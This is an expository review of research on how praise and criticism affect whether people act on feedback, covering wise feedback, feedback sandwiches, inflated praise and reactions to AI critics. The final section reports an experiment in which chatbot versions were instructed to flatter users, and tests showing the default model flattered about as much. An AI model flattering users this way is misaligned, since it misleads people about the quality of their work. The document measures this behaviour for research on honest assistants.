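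A count also treats every comment as equal, so praise for the greeting offsets the warning that the shop can't find her order. Even if praise placed around criticism makes people more willing to listen, a fixed ratio would give a poor draft and an excellent one the same mixture. Users may well notice this, since even elementary-school pupils can tell when praise is too lavish, according to Edutopia.

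## Experiments on how criticism is framed

Feedback with the same number of compliments can still differ in what it praises, where the praise appears, and whether the reviewer explains why she is criticising the work. Experimenters can vary these features while keeping the criticism the same. This tests the buffer hypothesis, that praise makes criticism easier to act on, more directly than the meta-analyses and the ratio studies do.

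### Praise and the reviewer's motive

Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999), in *The mentor's dilemma*, asked 45 Black and 48 White college students to write a letter commending a favourite teacher, and told them a journal would publish the best ones. Each draft carried a photograph of its writer, so the White reviewer could apparently see the student's race. A week later the students came back for their feedback, which was largely negative.

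The reviewer marked every student's spelling and grammar errors, commented on weaknesses of style, and put two ticks beside good points. One group got nothing more. A second group also got a positive buffer, in which the reviewer said they had done a good job and made a number of good points. A third group got wise feedback, in which the reviewer referred to the high standards needed for publication and said the student could meet them.

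After plain criticism, Black students were more likely than White students to think the reviewer was biased, and they reported the least motivation to revise. Wise feedback removed both differences, but the buffer did not. Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, including Cohen, write in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2013) that the buffer failed to improve Black students' responses over plain criticism.

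Praise may still have helped a little. The racial gap in suspicion of bias was somewhat smaller with praise than without it, and Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Teacher-made assessment strategies* (2015) reports that plain criticism left students of both races less motivated. Whether the reviewer added praise or wise feedback mattered less for White students. The textbook describes the wise feedback as including the same praise. If that is right, the experiment shows that praise alone was not enough for Black students, but not whether wise feedback would work without it.

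Yeager and colleagues explain the result in terms of trust. A Black student who gets a page of corrections from a White reviewer can take them as help or as a sign that the reviewer thinks little of Black students. He will probably take them as help if he trusts the reviewer, but may dismiss them otherwise. He can't tell from a compliment what the reviewer thinks of him, because a reviewer with low expectations might also praise mediocre work. Yeager says in UT Austin's *African American Students May Improve Grades if Teachers Convey High Standards* (2013) that such praise may seem patronising and could lower self-esteem. A statement of high standards gives the student a different explanation for the criticism, and the assurance lets him know that the reviewer doesn't think he is incapable.

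A second experiment by Cohen and colleagues separated the statement of high standards from the assurance that students could meet them. The statement alone was enough to stop Black students suspecting more bias than White students did, but their motivation remained lower unless the reviewer also gave the assurance. A student can think a reviewer fair and still expect to fail. In a later experiment, Cohen told students only that they could do better, without mentioning high standards, and this didn't help either. Yeager and colleagues suggest that this assurance alone may sound like a promise of rising from terrible to mediocre.

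All of this concerns what students said about their motivation immediately after reading the feedback. Nobody recorded whether they went on to revise anything.

### Wise notes on pupils' essays

Yeager and colleagues ran two experiments at a suburban middle school in the north-eastern United States. Pupils aged 12 and 13 wrote a five-paragraph essay about a personal hero. Their teachers, all White, commented on the drafts as they normally would, with suggestions, corrections and some encouragement, such as "Very thoughtful paragraph". The researchers then attached one of two notes at random to each essay. The teachers had handwritten a stack of each note in advance, and the researchers hid the notes in folders so that the teachers could not see which pupil got which.

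The wise note gave the teacher's reason for commenting: "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The control note said only that the comments were there "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". Both versions kept the teachers' own encouragement, so the experiments measure the effect of adding an explanation of the criticism to ordinary comments that already contain some praise, not the effect of removing praise.

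In Study 1, 22 Black and 22 White pupils had about a week to hand in an optional revision of their essay. Study 2 took place a year later with the same teachers and 44 new pupils. The teachers required a revision, and 79% of pupils handed one in. The figures below are not statistically adjusted.

| Outcome | Control note | Wise note |
|---|---|---|
| Black pupils who revised (Study 1) | 27% | 64% |
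| White pupils who revised (Study 1) | 64% | 82% |
| Black pupils' revised essays, out of 15 (Study 2) | 9.33 | 11.50 |
| White pupils' revised essays, out of 15 (Study 2) | 11.55 | 12.13 |
| Teacher's suggestions carried out, all pupils (Study 2) | 2.58 | 4.93 |

The large gap in the first row is between three pupils out of eleven and seven out of eleven. Without adjustment, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. After adjusting for sex, teacher and first-draft score, Yeager and colleagues put the shares at 17% and 71%, a difference that just reached statistical significance. The adjusted figures for White pupils were 62% and 87%, which was not a significant difference. However, the note's effect did not differ significantly between Black and White pupils, so the experiment can't show that the note works only for Black pupils.

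The last row of the table is the most relevant to uptake. Research assistants who didn't know which note a pupil had received checked which of the teacher's suggestions the pupil had carried out. One added sentence raised the average number carried out from 2.19 with the control note to 5.54 with the wise note, after adjustment for the length of the first draft and the number of errors marked on it. The increase was significant for both Black and White pupils.

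Acting on more suggestions did not clearly help everyone. Experienced teachers from outside the school, who also didn't know which note a pupil had got, regraded the essays. They scored Black pupils' revisions almost two points higher after the wise note, but White pupils' revisions only 0.15 points higher, even though the White pupils had made more corrections too. The groups are so small that this could easily be chance. Fixing spelling may also do little for a grade based on how well each paragraph serves its purpose.

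The pupils had answered surveys about whether their school treated them fairly, which allowed a rough test of the trust explanation. Among Black pupils with low trust in Study 1, an estimated 0% revised with the control note and 82% with the wise note. Among those with high trust, the estimate was 33% with either note. This result comes from only 22 pupils, and Yeager and colleagues call it tentative, but Study 2 showed the same pattern in the quality of the revisions. The wise note also seemed to slow or halt a decline in trust among the low-trust pupils over the following two and a half months.

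Study 3 took place at a public high school in New York and did not change the feedback itself. Some of the 76 students read testimonials, supposedly from older students, saying that critical comments mean a teacher has high standards and believes in you. The rest read neutral testimonials or did puzzles. By the end of the semester, Black students who had read about high standards averaged 74.4 out of 100 in their main subjects, after adjustment, compared with 70.7 for Black students in the other groups. They got a D or worse in 23% of their courses, compared with 43%. Since nobody had softened any comments, this supports the idea that how students interpret criticism matters. But grades can rise for many reasons, and the researchers did not observe whether these students acted on feedback more often.

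All three experiments were small. Yeager and colleagues calculated only a 35% probability that all three would give significant results, assuming the true effects were as large as the ones they measured. Small experiments that reach significance also tend to overestimate effects, because with about eleven people in a group, only a very large difference will be significant. It is therefore plausible that wise feedback increases revision, but a developer shouldn't expect the revision rate to more than double.

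Yeager (2017) reports that wise feedback in the spring of seventh grade also improved Black pupils' discipline records the following year and their later college outcomes. Such lasting effects would be remarkable for so brief an intervention, and they would need to be replicated in a large study before anyone relied on them.

### Wise feedback where trust is already high

The first conceptual replication, *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024), tested the same idea in a different setting and did not reproduce the effect. Researchers randomly assigned 94 undergraduates to receive either a message expressing the instructor's high expectations and belief in them or a control message. The researchers note that these students already trusted their university and instructors when the study began, and that their trust stayed high in both groups.

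On the trust account, the message then had little suspicion to remove. This fits Study 1, where the note made no difference for Black pupils with high trust. But this explanation came after the fact, and the experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect. With 47 people in each group, a study would miss even a medium effect of 0.5 about one time in three. Deciding between these explanations would require giving the same message to many students who trust their instructors and many who don't.

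If high trust explains the result, wise feedback may add little for many users of AI assistants, because people who paste an email into a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it presumably already trust its comments to some extent.

*Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) describes a large project that developed an online course to teach wise feedback to teachers. The project did not examine pupils' work, so it doesn't settle whether assurance works. In the main pilot, 27 of the 36 teachers recruited finished the introductory module, and they rated it 4 out of 5 for usefulness. Pupils who thought their teacher believed in them were somewhat more likely to say they paid attention to feedback (a correlation of 0.26). This could be because assurance works, or because able, hard-working pupils get more of it.

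One of their results does suggest why an explicit explanation might be necessary. Some teachers were more confident than others that their pupils knew why they received criticism, but those teachers' classes did not report knowing the reason any better. This is weak evidence because there were only 24 classes, but a teacher's good intentions may be much less obvious to pupils than to the teacher.

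### Praise before and after criticism

Managers often learn to give criticism between two positive comments, a method called the feedback sandwich. Supporters say it makes criticism more acceptable and less stressful. Critics say the praise hides the message, or that employees soon recognise the pattern and ignore the opening compliment while they wait for the bad news.

Many people who receive feedback sandwiches think they work. In two studies, one with 20 participants and one with 350, third-year medical students exchanged written comments on their patient notes. The students believed feedback sandwiches improved their later work, but the studies found no evidence of improvement. *Sandwich With a Side of Motivation* describes an experiment in which the sandwich had no effect on how motivated people said they were, although earlier research had found that people see it as useful and effective.

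*Should You Order the Feedback Sandwich?* (Henley and DiGennaro Reed, 2015) measured performance directly, but with only eight students. The students folded brochures, stuffed envelopes, collated packets and filed timesheets in five-minute sessions. On each of three tasks, they always heard one correction and two positive comments, in an order that depended on the task. They heard no feedback on the fourth. Half the students heard the comments right after a session, and half just before the next session of the same task. The table shows the average change in working speed from the period before any feedback.

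| Order of comments | Heard before the next session | Heard right after a session |
|---|---|---|
| Correction, praise, praise | −1.9% | +3.4% |
| Praise, correction, praise (sandwich) | −9.4% | −1.1% |
| Praise, praise, correction | −19.8% | −14.2% |
| No feedback | +6.8% | −17.8% |

In both groups, people worked faster when the correction came earlier. Henley and DiGennaro Reed suggest that people may attend mostly to what they hear first. That would be a reason for an assistant to mention the missing order number before it compliments the greeting. But the ranking held only on average. The sandwich worked best for two students and worst for another. Timing should also have made no difference when there was no feedback, yet the two groups of four differed by almost 25 percentage points in that condition, which suggests how much such small groups can vary.

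The outcome measure is also a problem, because it was speed, while the corrections concerned quality, such as making sure that all the timesheets faced forward. Someone who followed the corrections carefully might slow down, which would count as worse performance. Every kind of feedback also contained the same two compliments, so the experiment provides some evidence on where to put praise, but none on whether to remove it.

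*Sandwich feedback* (Prochazka, Ovcari and Durinik, 2020) did vary whether feedback included praise, and of these experiments its setup is the closest to getting feedback from a chatbot. 91 university students solved 12 secondary-school maths problems. A computer then gave one group an explanation of their mistakes and another group the same explanation between two general positive statements. A third group got no feedback. Everyone had up to ten minutes to prepare for a second set of similar problems. The group that got the positive statements spent longer preparing and solved more of the new problems than either of the other groups.

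The positive statements were unrelated to how well the students had done, so for those who had done badly they were flattery. Removing them would have made the feedback more honest but, judging by this result, less effective. This is the clearest evidence in this group of experiments for the worry that more honest assistants will give less effective feedback. It also counts against the all-clear hypothesis, under which praise should have led students to prepare less.

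These results may not generalise. Each group had only about thirty people, and Prochazka and colleagues ask for replications, partly because they can't tell whether the order of the comments mattered or just the presence of praise. The students also knew that another set of problems was coming, so praise was unlikely to persuade them that they had finished, but someone who is told that her complaint email is excellent can send it at once. The all-clear hypothesis may therefore fail in a test with a compulsory second round and still hold for emails.

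*Sandwich With a Side of Motivation* incorrectly cites this experiment as evidence that the sandwich may not affect performance. Prochazka and colleagues found that it did.

### Inflated praise and the choice of challenges

Praise can also affect what people attempt next. In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues studied inflated praise, which they define as praise containing a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect" that signals a very positive evaluation. This is slightly different from flattery, since a drawing can deserve such praise.

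In two studies, adults gave more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem. In the first, 712 adults, mostly parents, wrote what they would say to various imaginary children. They wrote inflated praise 33% of the time when the description suggested low self-esteem and 18% when it suggested high self-esteem. In the second, 114 parents gave their own children maths exercises at home. A quarter of the parents' praise was inflated, and children with lower self-esteem received more inflated praise.

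In the main experiment, 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a Dutch science museum copied a Van Gogh painting of wild roses, and a fictitious professional painter supposedly looked at their drawings. Each child was randomly assigned a note from the painter that called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", called it "beautiful", or gave no opinion. The children then chose what to draw next from four pairs of figures, each with an easy and a difficult version. The experimenter told them that they might make many mistakes with the difficult ones but would learn a lot.

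On average, the type of praise made no difference to how many difficult figures the children chose. But children with low self-esteem chose fewer after "incredibly beautiful" than after "beautiful", and children with high self-esteem chose more. In the statistical model, the decrease occurs among children more than 1.3 standard deviations below the average for self-esteem, and the increase among those more than half a standard deviation above it. If self-esteem follows a bell curve, about one child in ten is in the first group and about three in ten are in the second.

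Brummelman and colleagues checked whether inflated praise put off children with low self-esteem because it seemed insincere. These children rated it as sincere as ordinary praise. The researchers' explanation, which they had in mind from the start, is that a child who hears that her drawing is incredibly beautiful thinks she must do incredibly well again, so she avoids hard figures that might reveal her shortcomings. They did not measure this fear. In *The Praise Paradox*, Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman (2016) argue that praise of the person, such as "You're smart!", can backfire in the same children.

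If that explanation is right, inflated praise can discourage people by setting a high standard, but wise feedback also sets a high standard and can encourage them. This is probably because wise feedback includes an assurance that they can reach the standard and comments that show them how. That would fit the results for the undergraduates who heard only about high standards, who became less suspicious but didn't regain their motivation.

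The museum experiment provides only indirect evidence about honest assistants. The children got no criticism to act on, and Brummelman and colleagues expect adults to be less affected by praise than children. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that calling good work "incredible" is harmless, because a beginner who hears that about her first short story may decide not to risk a second.

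### Assurance from an assistant that does not know the user

If a developer adds the wise sentence to an assistant's instructions, the assistant may have little basis for saying it. The sentence makes a factual claim, that this person can reach the standard, and Yeager and colleagues chose carefully who received it. They included only pupils with B and C averages. Pupils with a D or an F would probably have thought the note insincere, because their record gave the teacher no grounds for high expectations. The teachers had also had months to get to know their pupils by the spring, whereas an assistant that meets the woman with the wrong headphones for the first time has seen only five sentences by her.

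The teachers in the experiment wrote the notes in advance, and the notes were assigned at random, so they did not depend on what the teachers knew about each pupil. If the notes worked, it was because pupils believed that the teacher had written the note with them in mind. An assistant that told every user "I know you can do this" would rely on the same belief, with much less to support it. The sentence would appear whether or not the user could improve the draft, so she would learn nothing about herself from it. It would be another kind of flattery when the assistant had no grounds for saying it.

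Users may discount a chatbot's assurance. In an experiment reported in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students had two tutoring sessions and believed that a human taught one and an AI the other, though the same person taught both. Some said they wrote more casually to the supposed human and more curtly to the supposed AI because they expected the two to differ in how well they understood questions. The paper also cites a finding by Nazaretsky and colleagues that revealing whether a human or an AI wrote feedback affected students' evaluations of it, particularly of how genuine the AI feedback seemed. That finding concerns students' perceptions, so a chatbot's assurance might still make people revise more.

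An assistant that doesn't know her can still honestly reassure her about the task. It can say "The order number is in your confirmation email, and adding it will take a minute" because what it has read supports this. The remark also tells her how to improve, which raised motivation after criticism in the experiments that Fong and colleagues pooled. An assistant with access to her earlier complaints could add that the last one had every detail in the first line.

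Flattery makes an assistant's claim to high standards less believable. A teacher who calls every essay excellent can't plausibly explain her corrections by saying that she expects a lot, and neither can a chatbot whose praise hardly varies with the quality of the work. A developer who wants to try wise feedback would probably have to remove the flattery first. Even then, wise feedback might make little difference, because it addresses the suspicion that the reviewer looks down on the recipient, and many users may never have suspected a chatbot of that.

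## Why people avoid criticism, and whether it matters that a machine gives it

People may not want to hear what is wrong with their work, even from a reviewer they trust completely. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2022), in *You Think Failure Is Hard?*, review evidence that people avoid bad news even when it could help them. In one study, more than 10% of people who took an HIV test never came back for the result. Investors tend to stop checking their finances when the stock market falls. If users treat an assistant's criticism the same way, mentioning more faults will achieve little.

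### Learning from failure

The best evidence that people fail to learn from criticism comes from *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019), which reports five studies with 1,674 people. In one version of its guessing game, a player sees two symbols from an invented script and guesses which one represents an animal. Chance decides whether she is then told that she was right or wrong. Because there are only two symbols, either answer tells her which one represents the animal. Later she sees the same symbols and earns a bonus if she correctly says which one represents a non-living object.

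Players told they had guessed right did better on the later test than players told they had guessed wrong. More than 300 American telemarketers played a version about customer service, and those told they were wrong scored no better than chance on the test. Players still learned less from failure than from success when the bonus was ten times their basic payment.

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach attribute much of this to self-threat. In one variant, people who read "You are incorrect!" remembered their own answers less well a few minutes later than people who got no feedback, which suggests they had stopped paying attention. In another, failure lowered players' self-esteem, and that drop statistically accounted for some of the difference in learning.

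Another variant removed the threat for half the participants by having them watch someone else play and see that person's feedback. Players again learned less from their own failures than from their successes, but observers learned equally well from both. This suggests that the woman with the wrong headphones might learn more from a missing order number in a stranger's email than from the same fault in her own.

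There is a serious objection to the symbol game, set out in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*. Suppose a player ignores the feedback and sticks to her guess that the left-hand symbol is the animal. On the test she will say that the right-hand one is the object. That answer counts as correct if she heard that her guess was right, and as incorrect if she heard that it was wrong, although she learned nothing in either case. With invented numbers, say that half of each group learn from the feedback and that 70% of the rest stick to their guess. The scores are then

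after success: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%

after failure: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%.

The groups learned equally, but their scores differed by 20 points. The commentary also describes an experiment that reproduced the gap without giving anyone feedback.

*Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures”* argues that people in the original game have no reason to stick to a first guess once they have better information. The results from observers can't settle the matter, because observers had made no first guess to stick to. Removing the threat to the self therefore also removed the scoring problem. The poorer memory after failure is harder to explain by consistency alone. Some people probably do stop paying attention, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how many.

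Later experiments found conditions that shrink the gap. In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) ran the symbol game twice, with 260 people each time. In the first experiment, everyone could finish with between $0.50 and $2.00, but some people were told they would gain 50 cents for each right answer on the test, and others that they would start with $2.00 and lose 50 cents for each wrong one. In the second, some people also saw the correct answer after each guess. The table shows how much better people did after success than after failure.

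| Version of the game | Advantage of success over failure (d) |
|---|---|
| Gain money for right answers | 1.23 |
| Lose money for wrong answers | 0.26 |
| Hear only "correct" or "incorrect" | 0.71 |
| Also see the correct answer | 0.31 |

Neither 0.26 nor 0.31 differs significantly from zero. Describing the payment as a loss had a clear effect. The effect of showing the correct answer was less clear, because chance could plausibly explain the drop from 0.71 to 0.31. Still, someone who stands to lose money if her email fails may well listen to criticism that she would ignore in a game.

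*Learning from failure* (2024) reports six more experiments, with 1,306 people. Changing "your answer" to "the answer" did not remove the gap, so making the wording slightly less personal is probably not enough. But the gap disappeared when the task followed a rule and people got a short explanation of the rule after the feedback. In some conditions, people who had failed learned new material better than people who had succeeded. These results are closer to the older view that feedback does more by correcting errors than by confirming right answers. Gok and Fyfe's *Learning from Failure with Self vs Task Focused Feedback* traces that view through decades of research.

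These results limit what a developer can conclude from the guessing game. If an assistant's plain feedback is only "this email is weak", users may well ignore it. There is much less reason to expect this when the assistant names the fault and says how to fix it.

### Avoiding the critic

People can also escape criticism by avoiding whoever gives it. Green, Gino and Staats (2016) argue in *Shopping For Confirmation* that people feel threatened when a colleague rates them lower than they rate themselves, so those who can choose whom they deal with distance themselves from that colleague and look for others who are less likely to contradict them.

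In one laboratory study, 56.2% of people who got feedback below their own self-rating then asked their partner for advice, compared with 70.1% of people whose feedback confirmed their view of themselves. Once the researchers controlled for how threatened people felt, the type of feedback had almost no further effect. A second laboratory study found the same result even when the confirming feedback only matched people's self-ratings, so the pleasure of unexpected praise can't explain the whole difference.

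An assistant is even easier to drop than a colleague, since a user only has to close the window. But people can avoid a critic and still act on the criticism, for example by fixing every fault a colleague pointed out and then never asking him again. This research also calls for particular caution because Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct, which she denies, in four other papers. It would be unwise to rely on the result until researchers unconnected to her have repeated it.

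### Who wants criticism

Not everyone avoids criticism. In *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011) surveyed 87 American undergraduates taking either beginners' French or advanced French literature classes. The students rated, from 1 to 7, their interest in an instructor who emphasised what students did well and in one who emphasised their mistakes and how to fix them.

Advanced students preferred the instructor who emphasised mistakes (5.45) to the one who gave praise (4.25). Beginners wanted praise more than advanced students did, but they were about equally interested in both instructors (4.92 and 4.96). Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's review cites this research as evidence that novices routinely avoid negative feedback, which overstates the result for the French classes.

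Finkelstein and Fishbach attribute the difference to how each group uses feedback. A beginner is still deciding whether French is worth the effort and whether she can learn it, so hearing what she got right encourages her to continue. An advanced student has already decided, so she uses feedback to judge whether she is improving fast enough, and hearing about her mistakes motivates her. A simpler explanation is that people learn most from feedback that is unusual for them, and success is rarer for beginners. Finkelstein and Fishbach reply that this explanation holds only if teachers judge both groups by the same standard, which teachers often don't do.

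Experience also affected what people did after criticism. In a second study, members of environmental organisations became more likely to donate to an environmental cause after negative feedback on their habits, while other students donated less. Members may differ from other students in many ways, so the researchers ran three further studies in which they manipulated expertise instead of just measuring it, and they report the same shift towards negative feedback.

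Finkelstein and Fishbach specify that positive feedback should be constructive and "not be needlessly flattering", so their results support telling a beginner what she has done well, but not telling her that poor work is good. An assistant that stopped giving earned praise as well as flattery might suit an office manager who writes complaints every week but discourage someone writing her first complaint.

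People who could give criticism often underestimate how welcome it would be. In a pilot study for *Just Letting You Know* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022), a researcher with food or lipstick on her face surveyed people, and only 2.6% of them told her about it. Five experiments with 1,984 people then compared how much people wanted feedback with how much others thought they did. Across ten situations, from food in someone's teeth to rudeness in emails, would-be critics underestimated the other person's wish for feedback (d = 0.49). The gap was larger when more was at stake, according to *Give More Feedback*, the researchers' article for the magazine Behavioral Scientist. Friends who gave each other feedback in real time also underestimated how much it was wanted.

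Gino is a co-author here too, so the same caution applies. If the finding is right, developers who keep an assistant flattering because they think users can't bear criticism may be making the same mistake as the people who kept quiet about the lipstick. But someone who wants feedback may still not use it. She can sincerely ask what is wrong with her email and stop reading at the second fault. Food on someone's face is also easy to wipe off and doesn't reflect on their ability.

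### Criticism from a machine

Most of this research concerns criticism from other people. In the online versions of the guessing game, however, the verdict appeared on a screen, with nobody there to think less of the player. If players learned less because their pride was hurt, a machine's verdict can evidently hurt people's pride.

Criticism might still hurt less from a machine than from a person. In Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, people who had suffered something like a rude remark reported less fear of being judged when they received emotional support from an AI rather than a person. This held in both real and simulated conversations. Raveendhran and Foulk think this is because people don't expect an AI to have a social motive for judging them. However, the AI was offering sympathy, so the finding may not apply when an AI evaluates someone's essay.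 The studies also recorded only what people said they felt.

#### Loss of face and willingness to act

An employee whose manager criticises her may worry more about losing face than about whether the criticism is right. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Feedback Valence and Feedback Source on Employee Feedback Adoption*, tested whether an AI avoids this problem. They asked Chinese employees to imagine getting performance feedback from a manager or an AI system, in two experiments with 208 and 287 usable responses. People were more willing to adopt negative feedback when it came from the AI, and positive feedback when it came from the manager. In the second experiment, loss of face helped explain why people resisted the manager's criticism more. A two-round survey of 307 delivery workers also supported this explanation.

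*Acceptance and motivational effect of AI-driven feedback in the workplace* (2024) reports two experiments by German researchers with conflicting results. In the first, 263 people, about half of them students, imagined getting feedback at work. They rated criticism as slightly more accurate and more motivating when it came from an AI than from a human supervisor. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 449 people, nearly all of them employed, who rated the human's feedback higher whether it was positive or negative. The second result deserves more weight because the sample was larger and closer to the people the question is about.

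Whether feedback came from a human or an AI had a much larger effect on people's intention to ask for more than on their acceptance of the feedback. In the second German experiment, intention to ask for more averaged 5.0 out of 7 for the human and 3.1 for the AI (d of about 1.2), while the effect on acceptance was only about 0.3. The researchers suggest that when employees think of an AI as their regular evaluator, they start to worry about surveillance and losing their jobs. People might therefore accept a particular criticism from an AI and still not want to be judged by one.

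A more recent experiment found that employees were much less willing to act on criticism attributed to an AI than on the same criticism attributed to a manager. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) showed 192 Hungarian employees the same excerpt from an imagined performance review, which praised them for meeting deadlines and asked them to pay more attention to joint discussions. Willingness to correct the mistake averaged 6.02 out of 7 when the review was attributed to the manager and 4.43 when it was attributed to an AI. When the manager had supposedly written it and used AI to polish the wording, the average was 5.56, not significantly different from the version attributed to the manager alone.

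In the AI version, though, the manager had sent the AI's text unchanged. Employees may have resented the manager for not making the effort to write to them, which would fit their lower ratings of the relationship. People who ask a chatbot for feedback on an email wouldn't have that reason for resentment, because they don't expect a manager to write the reply. The excerpt also mixed praise with criticism, so the experiment can't show which one people received less well when it came from an AI.

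#### Shame, anger and withdrawal

*Shame or Anger?* (2026) found in a scenario experiment that criticism from a manager caused more shame, while criticism from an AI caused more anger. It proposes that this is because employees take a manager's criticism as a judgement by someone whose opinion counts, but see an AI's as rigid and impossible to argue with.

A survey in nine Chinese companies then linked shame to taking on responsibilities and looking for ways to improve, and anger to avoiding demanding tasks. The survey can't establish that the emotions caused the behaviour. If they did, a machine that spares people shame might also remove a reason to improve, and the anger might make them withdraw. The idea that shame motivates improvement is hard to reconcile with the account by Zhao and colleagues, in which embarrassment in front of a manager makes people resist feedback. But both could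 be true, since someone might reject a particular comment and still work harder to recover her standing.

A manager's criticism was less strongly linked to shame among employees who trusted that manager. Trust was also part of the explanation of wise feedback.

#### Later performance on real tasks

Thuillard, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *When humans and computers induce social stress through negative feedback*, observed what people did after criticism instead of asking them to imagine it. They gave 89 students a word puzzle designed to be very difficult. One group then got harsh feedback, with phrases such as "Extremely low score", that seemed to come from the experimenter's supervisor. A second group got the same feedback from what they believed was new deep-learning software, and a third got none. The first two groups both received the feedback on paper in an opaque folder, so only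 the supposed author differed.

The students then took tests of attention and creativity, and neither kind of criticism lowered their scores. The group with computer feedback thought of more uses for a brick than the group with none (6.0 points against 4.2), though that was the only significant difference among several measures. Both kinds made students stressed and angry. Anger did not differ significantly between the two, contrary to what *Shame or Anger?* would predict. Students found the human's criticism more distracting and the computer's less fair.

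Thuillard and colleagues suggest that calling the feedback unfair may have protected the students' self-esteem, which did not clearly fall. A chatbot user could do the same by deciding that the software hasn't understood her email, and so leave out the order number it needs. The experiment can't show how often that happens, because the feedback gave the students nothing to correct. With about thirty people in each group, the experiment would also miss a medium-sized effect on later performance about half the time.

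Earlier research on computer feedback is just as mixed. In the experiments that Thuillard and colleagues reviewed, mostly from 1985 to 2016, criticism from a computer sometimes improved later performance, sometimes made it worse, and sometimes made no difference. One of these experiments, by Van Dijk and Kluger, found that criticism improved performance on tasks that call for care, such as proofreading, and reduced it on tasks that call for imagination, such as product development. Checking an email for missing details is closer to proofreading, but asking for feedback on a short story may be closer to the imaginative tasks.

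### Why the comparisons disagree

None of these experiments varied how much an AI flattered people. They are relevant to the worry about honest assistants only as evidence on whether findings about human critics also apply to machines, and that evidence conflicts.

| Study | What people did | Criticism from AI, compared with criticism from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Imagined feedback at work; separate questionnaires | More willing to adopt it |
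| *Acceptance and motivational effect of AI-driven feedback in the workplace* | Imagined feedback at work | Slightly better accepted at first, worse in the replication |
| Marót and colleagues | Imagined a mixed review | Less willing to correct the mistake |
| *Shame or Anger?* | Imagined feedback at work; separate survey | Less shame, more anger |
| Thuillard and colleagues | Did real tests, before ChatGPT | Less fair, less distracting, similar later performance |

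Four of the five studies rely mainly on what people imagined they would feel or do, which people may predict badly. The students who took real tests felt stressed and angry but then performed about as well as everyone else. Marót and colleagues warn that the differences they found may be inflated, because they drew attention to who wrote the review and participants could have guessed the purpose of the study.

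Some of the disagreement may come from algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust or resist decisions by algorithms. In *Shame or Anger?*, criticism from AI was more strongly linked to anger among employees who were more averse to algorithms. A sample of people who dislike algorithms would then react worse to an AI critic than a sample of enthusiasts. General nervousness about AI seems less important, since it did not account for the differences between human and AI feedback when Marót and colleagues measured it. Attitudes also change as people get used to the technology, so students' reactions to unfamiliar software around 2020 may be a poor guide to how people treat a chatbot they use every day.

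Workplace power probably explains more. A manager can block a promotion, and so can an AI system whose scores the company uses. Employees might therefore welcome an AI for sparing them embarrassment or fear it as a judge they can't reason with, depending on which possibility the scenario brings to mind. A chatbot that comments on a complaint about headphones has no such power, and nobody else needs to see what it wrote, so both the shame and the anger ought to be weaker.

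It may also matter whether people asked for the criticism. Employees in the scenarios did not choose to have an AI evaluate them, but programmers who enter contests on the website Codeforces choose to submit their code to a machine. The machine tells them whether the code contains errors, but not what they are. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How AI can make us more receptive to negative feedback* (2024) describes an analysis of 988 such contests between 2010 and 2018, with more than 93,000 participants. The error reports helped contestants learn, and also helped them learn more from mistakes that rivals found in their code.

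The machine's feedback here was as bare as "incorrect" in the guessing game, yet people learned from it. They had entered a contest to improve, could try again, and had good reason to believe a machine built to catch nearly every error. Some of the apparent learning may come from practice, because error reports weren't assigned at random and people who attempt more problems get more of them. All the contests took place before conversational assistants were widely available, and the result of a code test is much harder to dispute than a chatbot's opinion of an email.

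The woman with the wrong headphones is in some ways more like the programmers than the employees. She asked for the comments, they can't damage her career, and she can check for herself whether the order number is missing. This should make plain criticism from an assistant easier to take than the workplace scenarios suggest. But she can send the email without fixing any of its faults, while the programmers can't score in their contest until their code works.

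## Experiments with AI comments on people's own work

The people in Naveed and Fain's email experiment were in much the same position as the woman with the wrong headphones. They were told that they didn't have to follow every comment and should use whatever feedback they believed would improve the email. The people who got the plainest comments were not the ones who changed their emails least. This is some evidence against the idea that plain criticism makes people stop listening, but several features of the experiment weaken it.

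### Four versions of one assistant

All four versions of the chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had instructions to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise, and change its position only for a good reason. The soft-sycophantic version could raise a concern, but only gently and after affirming what was reasonable in the user's view. The hard-sycophantic version had instructions never to say the user was wrong. The baseline version had no instructions about its manner.

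Each of the 198 people wrote two emails, using the same version of the chatbot for both. One was the complaint about the headphones, and the other was to a property manager about neighbours whose parties went on past midnight. The chatbot could suggest a word or a short phrase, but not rewrite the email.

Naveed and Fain also ran the four versions through published tests of sycophancy, one of which concerns feedback on people's work. Each version commented twice on the same poem, argument or piece of mathematics, once after the user said they really liked it. Another model then picked the more positive comment. If the user's remark made no difference, the comment that followed it would be picked about half the time. It was picked 65% of the time with the objective version, 95% with the baseline, 92% with the soft version and 90% with the hard one.

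By this measure, the model was as flattering by default as when it was instructed to flatter. The experiment is therefore better read as a comparison of one plainer assistant with three flattering ones than as a test of four levels of flattery. Even the plainer assistant tended to tell users what they wanted to hear.

### Longer emails with similar grades

The table shows how much people changed their emails between the first and final drafts. A larger edit distance means more change.

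| Version | Words added | Edit distance | Gain in grade (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.65 | 0.267 | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 8.88 | 0.226 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 6.69 | 0.194 | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.78 | 0.234 | 0.24 |

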